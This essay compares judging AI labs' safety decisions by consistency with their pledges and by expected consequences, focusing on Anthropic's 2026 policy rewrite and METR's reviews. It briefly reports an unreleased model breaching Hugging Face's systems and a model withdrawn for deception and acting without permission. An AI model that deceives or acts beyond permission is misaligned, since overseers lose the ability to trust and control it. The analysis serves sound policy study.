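# Judging AI Labs' Safety Decisions: Consistency or Consequences

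## Safety promises, release decisions and two ways of judging them

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, dropped a commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The pseudonymous commentator 1a3orn remarked that critics of the change mostly used the language of duty and broken promises, while its defenders mostly used the language of consequences and the greater good. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the remark in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

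The same split appears in arguments about every *frontier lab*, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier labs too. When one of them releases a model or lobbies on a bill, critics often point to the lab's earlier statements, and defenders often answer that the decision makes the world safer than the alternative would. The critics apply a *consistency standard*, judging a decision by whether it fits the lab's own statements, commitments and professed beliefs. The defenders apply a *consequence standard*, judging it by its expected effect on the world compared with the lab's other options.

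### What a frontier lab decides

Releasing a product is a lab's most visible choice, but the lab makes others earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. During research, staff train and test a model inside sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and during external deployment, outsiders get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

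A lab first has to decide whether to train at all. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and said its largest planned training run was still on hold.

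Internal use matters because, long before releasing a model to the public, a lab can use it to build the next one. A lab can also choose how far to release a model. It can offer the model through its own service, where it can monitor requests, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Publishing the weights lets anyone remove the model's safeguards.

Labs also lobby. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. A lobbying position, like a release, can be judged on whether it fits what the lab has said and whether it makes the world safer.

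### What labs say in public

A lab's most formal statement on safety is its *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In the December 2025 update of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, counted twelve companies with such a policy.

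Most frameworks contain *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, set out the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay its work if necessary to do so.

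In Karnofsky's worked example of an if-then commitment, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Part of the appeal was that people could sign up whether they expected such models soon or never.

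Labs' safety commitments vary widely in strictness. In the passages METR collected, OpenAI commits to halting development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind leaves more to its own judgement. It may proceed if, for example, it assesses that its measures have brought the risk to an "appropriate level". xAI sets numerical limits, requiring its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. METR does not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. A lab that has promised little has few promises to break, which is one reason why Anthropic, which has promised the most, comes up so often in arguments about consistency.

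Many of these promises include an *escape clause*, which lets a lab relax a commitment, usually because a rival has gone ahead without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky included one because he thought rules that only careful labs obey could let careless labs take the lead. OpenAI added one in April 2025, saying in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The 2025 wording may not survive, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Free Press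 Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

The policy Anthropic replaced in February 2026 had a similar clause. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that its *marginal risk* would be small. Marginal risk is the risk a lab's decision adds to the risk others have already created. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also admit the overall level of danger and press the US government for regulation.

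Hardly anyone outside the labs enforces these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But these developers still write their own, and all twelve companies in METR's survey provide for revising theirs. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low.

Labs also make pledges to governments. On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump described it as morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'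 Safety Accord*. The signatories say their companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Executives have also made looser statements, which tell the public what their companies believe but are not pledges with terms. In his essay, Amodei restates Anthropic's strategy, the *race to the top*, which means competing at the frontier so that Anthropic's safety practices spread to rivals and into law. He argues that a company run this way could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. That is a claim about a *counterfactual*, what would have happened otherwise, so it falls under the consequence standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that labs should not wait for legislation before strengthening safeguards, according to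 Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

Staff remarks are the hardest to weigh. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that, in years of conversations, no Anthropic employee had said the company would keep to its policy only if every other company adopted a similar one. The commenter did not object to Karnofsky's published wording, which included an escape clause. Anyone applying the consistency standard has to decide whether such conversations count as commitments by the lab.

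### One release, judged both ways

Suppose a lab pledges to hold back any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it has safeguards that reliably prevent this. It trains such a model before the safeguards are ready. A rival releases an equivalent model with weak safeguards, and the lab then releases its own.

A critic who judges the lab on consistency can fault it for saying it would hold back and then not doing so. If the pledge had an escape clause, the critic has to check whether the lab met its terms, which might require it to confirm that the rival's model was comparable and to announce the change. A lab that met the terms has kept its word, even if the result is dangerous.

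Judging the release by its consequences mostly means comparing it with what would happen if the lab held back. An attacker would lose little in that case, because the rival's model is already available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival's release put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent and the lab's release would raise it to 2.2, a marginal risk of 0.2 percentage points. If releasing keeps the lab at the frontier, and it uses that position for safety work that lowers the risk by 0.3 points, the net effect is a reduction of 0.1 points. If the release also leads a third lab to abandon its own pledge, and that adds half a point, the net effect is an increase of 0.4 points. The verdict can therefore depend on a number that nobody has measured, and the lab doing the estimating has a stake in the answer. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the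 research centre GovAI, that escape clauses in particular reward a lab for arguing that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't.

The lab could also have rewritten the pledge before releasing anything. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options in 2026: keep its pause commitment and pause, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they consider it more honest than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. A lab that changes its pledge first never breaks a promise still in force, but critics will still call it inconsistent, with some justification.

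### Four things people call inconsistency

The word covers several different complaints. One is a *deed against a promise*, as in the example, where the release went against a pledge that was still in force and had no escape clause. To prove this complaint, a critic needs a dated commitment and an act that falls within its terms.

When a lab rewrites its pledge, its *new statement conflicts with its old one*. Anthropic did this in February 2026. OpenAI did it on a smaller scale in April 2025, when it moved the risk of AI persuasion out of its safety framework and into other policies. A lab may reverse a pledge simply because it has learned something. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promises in an important way, but he still thought it better to say so openly than to break them silently later. Even after an honest announcement, people still have a complaint if they acted in *reliance*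 on the old statement, for example by taking a job or dropping an objection.

A lab can also *act against a belief it professes* without having made any promise. Williams and Freund accuse Anthropic of this, arguing that if it really thinks the problem is one of collective action, it should push harder for regulation "according to its own logic". They add that the political environment makes this difficult. Another possible example is that Anthropic kept releasing new models in autumn 2026 after Amodei called for a slowdown that September. The charge is weaker if the belief was that everyone should slow down together, since that implies little about what one lab should do alone. The researcher Andrew Critch has defended one open form of the practice, which he calls "reformative hypocrisy".

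Finally, someone may *apply a principle selectively*. A lab does this if it excuses its own release by arguing that the marginal risk is small, then condemns a rival for making the same argument. Critics can do it too. One reader of Mowshowitz's post was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for what the reader called "laughing at the idea of safety".

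### The decision, the decider and the criticism

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to 1a3orn that both sides were right. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it, so abandoning it was the right decision. But he also thought that people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz largely agreed, and added that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to honour its old commitments just because it had made them, if that meant a pause that made no sense. If so, many of the people 1a3orn was listening to were not contradicting each other, because the defenders were judging the decision while the critics were judging the company that made it.

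Both promises and release decisions can still be judged by either consistency or consequences. For a release decision, the two standards can lead to different judgments. The lab in the example broke its pledge but may have done no harm, while a lab that never promised anything can release a dangerous model without being inconsistent.

The two standards also differ on whether to trust the lab. Someone who cares about consistency counts the broken pledge against the lab even if the release turned out well, because others can't plan around a promise that the lab keeps only when it is easy to keep. Someone who cares about consequences asks whether the lab's next decisions will be good, and may trust a lab that drops a foolish rule more than one that follows it even when the result is disastrous. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's new position in roughly these terms, saying that it now offers statements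 of intent and that outsiders can decide whether to trust its leaders to choose wisely.

The two standards also apply to criticism of the labs. A criticism meets the consistency standard if it is true and the critic would make it against any lab, while the consequence standard judges it by its effects. Mowshowitz argued that public anger was what gave Anthropic a reason to keep its old commitments, which is a consequentialist reason for anger. But if critics are harshest on the lab that promised most, other labs may conclude that it is safer to promise less, and an accurate criticism could then leave the world worse off.

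Labs faced such decisions repeatedly in late 2026. In October, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too willing to proceed without permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic reciprocate with an if-then commitment to hold back its own larger models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI shipped an upgrade or someone else caught up. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next training run by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI releases an equivalent model during that pause, Anthropic will have to decide whether to release its own.

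## How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic said it would hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until the company had made the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a policy that has no such general commitment.

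### How the old commitment worked

Version 2.2 matched *capability thresholds* to *AI Safety Level (ASL) standards*. The thresholds were levels of ability at which a model became markedly more dangerous, and the standards were packages of protections, with higher numbers for stricter ones. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3, which meant guarding against misuse and against theft of the weights by criminals and other non-state attackers. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development, a threshold called AI R&D-5, needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop governments from stealing the weights. Anthropic never defined ASL-4 in detail.

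Anthropic had to show that a model was well below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it.

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't provide immediately, the company would first try stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as answering sensitive questions with a weaker model or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the risk was theft. It would also stop training equally capable models: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely. These detailed rules covered only ASL-3. For higher levels, Anthropic had made only the general commitment and a promise to define the safeguards before training a model that needed them.

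Anthropic allowed a narrow exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help stop it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this into a general escape clause, in a footnote to section 7.1.7, which covers how the company may change the policy. Anthropic could now invoke the clause if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic assumed that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" and did not commit to measuring it.

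The company had also revised the policy three times before 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and admitted some lapses under the old rules, including a round of tests that finished three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. On May 14, 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. None of these revisions changed the central promise, and Anthropic wrote in its 2024 changelog entry that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

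### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent stopgaps, or else withdraw the model and pause training | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
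| A close rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | No duty to delay |
| Governments might steal the weights | ASL-4 security at the highest thresholds | Strong security is a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Anthropic can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | Act as though it has | Discuss the question in a risk report |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards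 are as good as theirs. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell if either situation applies. Neither promise covers the case it was most worried about, in which close rivals have weak safeguards.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. It kept its ASL-3 protections and now promises to maintain them whatever rivals do, though Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep that promise.

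To make up for the dropped commitment, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that are "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress towards them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from all of Anthropic's released models and any internal ones that add significant risk. Anthropic also has to explain in these reports why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

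If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must also approve the report. The argument, previously an exception in a footnote, became a standard way to justify going ahead, with more supervision.

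### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment was a collective action problem. It argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also described what had gone wrong with the old one. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other labs to act jointly. But the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous,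 especially since stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the company doubted that it could meet the higher ASL standards alone.

Its evidence for that doubt is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND that describes the security level SL5 as "currently not possible". But the minimum for AI R&D-5 was ASL-4, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's SL4, one level lower. The RAND report is still relevant, because Anthropic had warned in 2025 that it might need more than the minimum, but the report doesn't show that the minimum was impossible to meet.

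Anthropic could have complied easily by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also claimed some successes for the old approach, saying that the policy had pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

The announcement does not contain the word "pause". Anthropic wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", and a reader would have to compare the two policies to learn what had been removed. Anthropic was clearer in the introduction to version 3.0, where it acknowledged that the previous policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level and that the new approach was a change.

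### Why strict thresholds discouraged declaring them

According to Williams and Freund, another justification for the rewrite was that the old rules gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached the AI R&D-5 threshold, it would have had to protect the model's weights from governments or pause, possibly for a long time. The tests rarely gave a clear answer, so staff had to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. They worked for Anthropic, and by concluding "not yet" they could avoid the risk of halting its next model, with no immediate consequences.

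This can distort the result even if nobody lies. Staff only have to keep interpreting ambiguous evidence in the convenient direction, or keep looking for a test that the model fails. The public then hears that the model is below the threshold, and governments miss the warning that the thresholds were supposed to give them.

Anthropic's rule was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. This was only a partial defence, because someone still had to decide how much doubt was too much. Anthropic was struggling with that decision two weeks before the rewrite. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could do a junior researcher's whole job remotely. It conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for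 sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic has also acted against this incentive. In May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its model needed them. By its own account, though, those safeguards came at a reasonable cost. The temptation to deny that a model has crossed a capability threshold grows with the cost of the safeguards required, and ASL-4 safeguards would have cost far more.

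Anthropic's remedy was to reduce what it had to do if it admitted that a model had crossed a threshold. It could instead have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed one. Version 3.0 goes only part of the way towards this, by requiring an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic described even this as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews existed.

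### Revisions, risk reports and METR's review

Anthropic had revised the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times by July 2026. In version 3.1, on April 2, it made explicit that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May the company adjusted its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, dated July 8, Anthropic said it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment requires it. It also narrowed access to the fully unredacted risk reports, which had been open to all staff with regular clearance, to a group of at least 200 people.

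Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated research, the successor to AI R&D-5, twice in these months. In April it specified that AI had to double the pace at which models improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. In July it decided that the threshold would also not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace flat. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The company called the April changes clarifications, and both decisions have a rationale. Both also ruled out a reading under which Anthropic would probably have reached the threshold sooner.

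Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) noted that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the company's August risk report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of what the company now publishes instead of a verdict that its safeguards meet a standard. Its case about misaligned models consists of eight claims, many of them graded by likelihood. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment.

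METR examined the report's section on automated research and had access to a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Anthropic had reported that AI progress was speeding up by a factor of less than 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

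METR published a broader study on the same day. Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). After reading the study and the policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

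Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drove the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers who want to rely on the new transparency still have to trust METR's summary of documents they can't see.

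### Declaring the threshold, and delaying a model

Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, dated a day before the amendment, Anthropic had written that it did not think this model met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's trajectory.

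The declaration is a first, weak test of the argument that Anthropic will be more willing to admit crossing a threshold when doing so doesn't trigger a pause. Under the old policy, the nearest equivalent threshold, AI R&D-5, would have required at least ASL-4 security. Under the new one, the company's own plan is to log and monitor all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and report on the results. Anthropic did admit a crossing, but nobody can tell how much of its candour came from version 3.0, because METR had just said publicly that it might have crossed months earlier, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things.

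The Roadmap has produced some results. In April Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months before the target date, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system was meant to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders who hunt for such flaws for rewards, and Anthropic itself judged that it did.

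On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay was close to the pause that Anthropic had stopped promising in February. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement and reports that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it has not made satisfactory progress by January. Amodei's accompanying essay has a section on the company's "voluntary actions", and he presented the delay as a step Anthropic had taken on its own. Anthropic was therefore still willing to delay a model after dropping the commitment, but outsiders could not have counted on it to do so.

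### The separate framework for California

Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its duties under California's SB 53. In version 3.0 of the scaling policy, Anthropic says the policy may meet some legal requirements but other documents will address the rest, partly because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds while the policy uses the term in its ordinary sense.

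Anthropic's more ambitious aims are in its scaling policy, which the company calls voluntary. Anthropic can therefore rewrite that policy, the one most people argue about, without necessarily changing the separate document that California can hold it to.

### A revisable policy that many readers took as binding

Anthropic was open about its power to change the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under Version 2.2, any change had to be proposed by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, then approved by the board after it consulted the Trust. The company had already revised the policy three times. In 2026 it said it had "always intended" the policy to be "a living document".

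Yet many people read the promise to pause as binding. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, even though the escape clause made the commitment conditional. They note that Karnofsky called the old pledges "implied unilateral commitments", while others insist they were stronger. Anthropic's own description in version 3.0 supports the stronger reading. Anthropic wrote that the earlier policy had committed it to acceptable risk levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is also how a reader who missed the footnote in version 2.2 would have understood it.

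Someone who judges Anthropic by consistency therefore has to explain what it broke, since it had reserved the right to change the policy and did so before the stricter safeguards were due. Someone who judges by consequences has to consider Anthropic's claim that the policy worked because it made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, which led teams across the company to hurry to build them. Those teams had less reason to hurry if they expected the company to drop the requirement once it became too burdensome.

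## The case for judging decisions by their expected consequences

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defended it mostly by pointing to its effects. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post he published the same day, he wished that people would judge the changes on their merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad or that it is fine. He thought it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but saw no value in making every policy hard to change.

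Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had read drafts of the new policy, expected few critics to ask whether it was "a good one with good consequences". He thought it was a substantial improvement, but said, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that he could name three significant flaws in it and expected to see none of them raised on X. Thomas accepted much of the anger about broken promises. He felt something like grief for the first version of the policy, and he said that he and other employees had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound firmer than they were. But a company can break its word and still end up with a better policy, so these concessions don't settle whether the new policy is good.

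Mowshowitz replied that the removal of the pause commitment deserved most of the attention, since it is harder to criticise the details of statements that no longer bind anyone. He still reviewed the details in a second post, and Williams and Freund did so in theirs, so Thomas was slightly too pessimistic.

### Why Karnofsky distrusts binding commitments

Karnofsky thinks a rigid commitment helps only if the people who made it foresaw the situation in which it would apply. Otherwise, it makes the right decision harder to take instead of the wrong one. People should therefore bind themselves less when they know less about the future.

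Karnofsky thinks the designers of the 2023 policies, himself included, knew too little. They imagined a single danger threshold, which a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to have evidence that would persuade governments to act. Anthropic's test results were ambiguous and left the company in what he calls a "grey zone", which he expects to be wide. A lab that had to pause on entering this zone would do so when it could persuade almost no one else to pause.

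Badly chosen commitments also do harm in the meantime. Karnofsky says he values business goals only as a means, but he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because staff who think a safety rule is unreasonable will follow only its letter and come to resent safety work in general. As an example, he says Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, to stop thieves from copying its models. He thought this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller security improvements that would have helped against many more kinds of attack.

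This is a good argument against detailed promises about technology that doesn't exist yet, but a weaker one against promises in general. People also make promises because they expect to be tempted later. A lab that couldn't foresee the right decision in 2023 may not see it clearly in 2026 either if a competitor is about to launch. Karnofsky calls the worry about motivated reasoning "fair as far as it goes".

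### The case against pausing alone

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued against a unilateral pause in remarks to TIME that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". He argued that Anthropic would probably lose its relevance as a lab that understands the frontier, and that its own work added no risk if others were going ahead anyway.

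Karnofsky thinks that if a lab paused, some companies close behind the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity and would find it easier to raise money and hire. He expected the pausing lab to look deluded in the political climate of early 2026. He also thinks that a lab has more influence while it is winning, just as the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw.

Some people outside the company agree. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, wrote that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement. By 2026 he thought racing was the right move, both for profit and for most people now alive.

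None of them believes that a lab should never stop. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could become a good idea. He has a private document on the circumstances that would call for one, but he objects to promising a pause in advance.

### The argument in steps

Put as a procedure, the argument has four steps.

1. List the options the lab really has.
2. For each option, estimate what rivals and governments would do.
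3. Add up the total risk in each case, including the risk from other labs' models.
4. Choose the option with the lowest total.

The third step separates this approach from ordinary product safety. If people judged a lab only by the harm its own models might do, the lab could get a perfect score by closing down, even if a more careless company then hired its staff and took its customers. A full calculation would also count the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, which usually favour going ahead.

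Karnofsky preferred to rewrite the policy early and explain why, though he did not think it would have been obviously wrong for Anthropic to keep the old policy and invoke its escape clause when the time came. He reasoned roughly that staff would struggle with two incompatible plans in the meantime, and he doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone while the evidence was ambiguous. Other developers might instead conclude that a company can scrap its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. These reasons are all predictions about how people would respond, and a critic can dispute each one without mentioning promises.

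The first step is easy to get wrong, because a lab can make its favourite option look good by comparing it only with a terrible one. A choice between carrying on and shutting down leaves out slowing down for a few weeks, keeping a model internal, staying slightly behind the leader, or stopping if others do. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic suggested the last of these in June 2026, proposing a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development that the leading labs would have to join, with a credible way to show that they had slowed. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, on Tech Trenches, dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

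### Where past statements come in

Someone who judges purely by consequences gives a lab's old promise no weight of its own. Two labs might have the same models, rivals and safeguards, but only one has promised to pause. If a pause by either lab would raise the total risk, a consequentialist wants neither to pause, unless breaking the promise would itself do enough damage to change the answer.

If a lab breaks a promise, regulators may stop believing what labs tell them, employees may leave, and rivals may decide that agreements with the lab are worthless. These effects count among the expected consequences of breaking the promise. Habryka, who thinks Anthropic broke its word, remarked that it isn't hard to make the consequentialist case for holding people accountable when they break promises.

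Karnofsky did consider such effects. He asked whether dropping the commitment would start a race to the bottom, and whether regulators would now see companies' safety standards as empty talk. He thought the effect on regulators was unclear, since they might conclude that companies don't intend to meet their own standards unilaterally, or that the matter can't be left to companies. He considered both conclusions mostly true. His answer is frank but covers only part of the damage. Mowshowitz thinks the broken promises also made future coordination harder, both among labs and between labs and governments, and Karnofsky doesn't estimate that harm.

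### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful lab leaves the frontier. If it stays, its safer practice removes 1 percentage point, because it finds better safeguards and other labs copy them. But its presence also makes everyone race faster, which adds *x* points. The total risk if the lab stays is therefore

10 − 1 + *x* = 9 + *x* percent.

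Staying helps only if *x* is below 1. If *x* is 0.2, the total falls to 9.2 percent and the lab should stay. If *x* is 3, the total rises to 12 percent, and the lab makes the world more dangerous even though its own models may be the safest on the market.

People don't have to agree on the 10 percent starting risk, which is useful because estimates of the overall danger vary widely. If the starting risk were 30 percent and the other two numbers were unchanged, staying would still help only if *x* were below 1. The starting risk does matter if the lab's safety work removes a share of the danger. Removing a tenth of it would lower a 10 percent risk by 1 percentage point and a 30 percent risk by 3, so a pessimist could have more reason than an optimist to want a careful lab at the frontier.

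The verdict depends on *x*, which is the hardest number to estimate. Anthropic's staff can list the safeguards they have built and see which ones rivals adopt. To estimate *x*, they would have to know how much sooner Google or OpenAI trained its next model because of Claude, and how much investors would have spent on AI if Anthropic had never existed.

The lab also needs to consider the less likely values of *x*, not only its best guess. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that *x* is 0.2, in which case staying does good, and a 20 percent chance that *x* is 5, in which case staying does harm. The average value of *x* is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.16, so the expected total is 10.16 percent. The lab should therefore leave, even if it honestly and correctly believes that staying would probably help.

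### The race to the top

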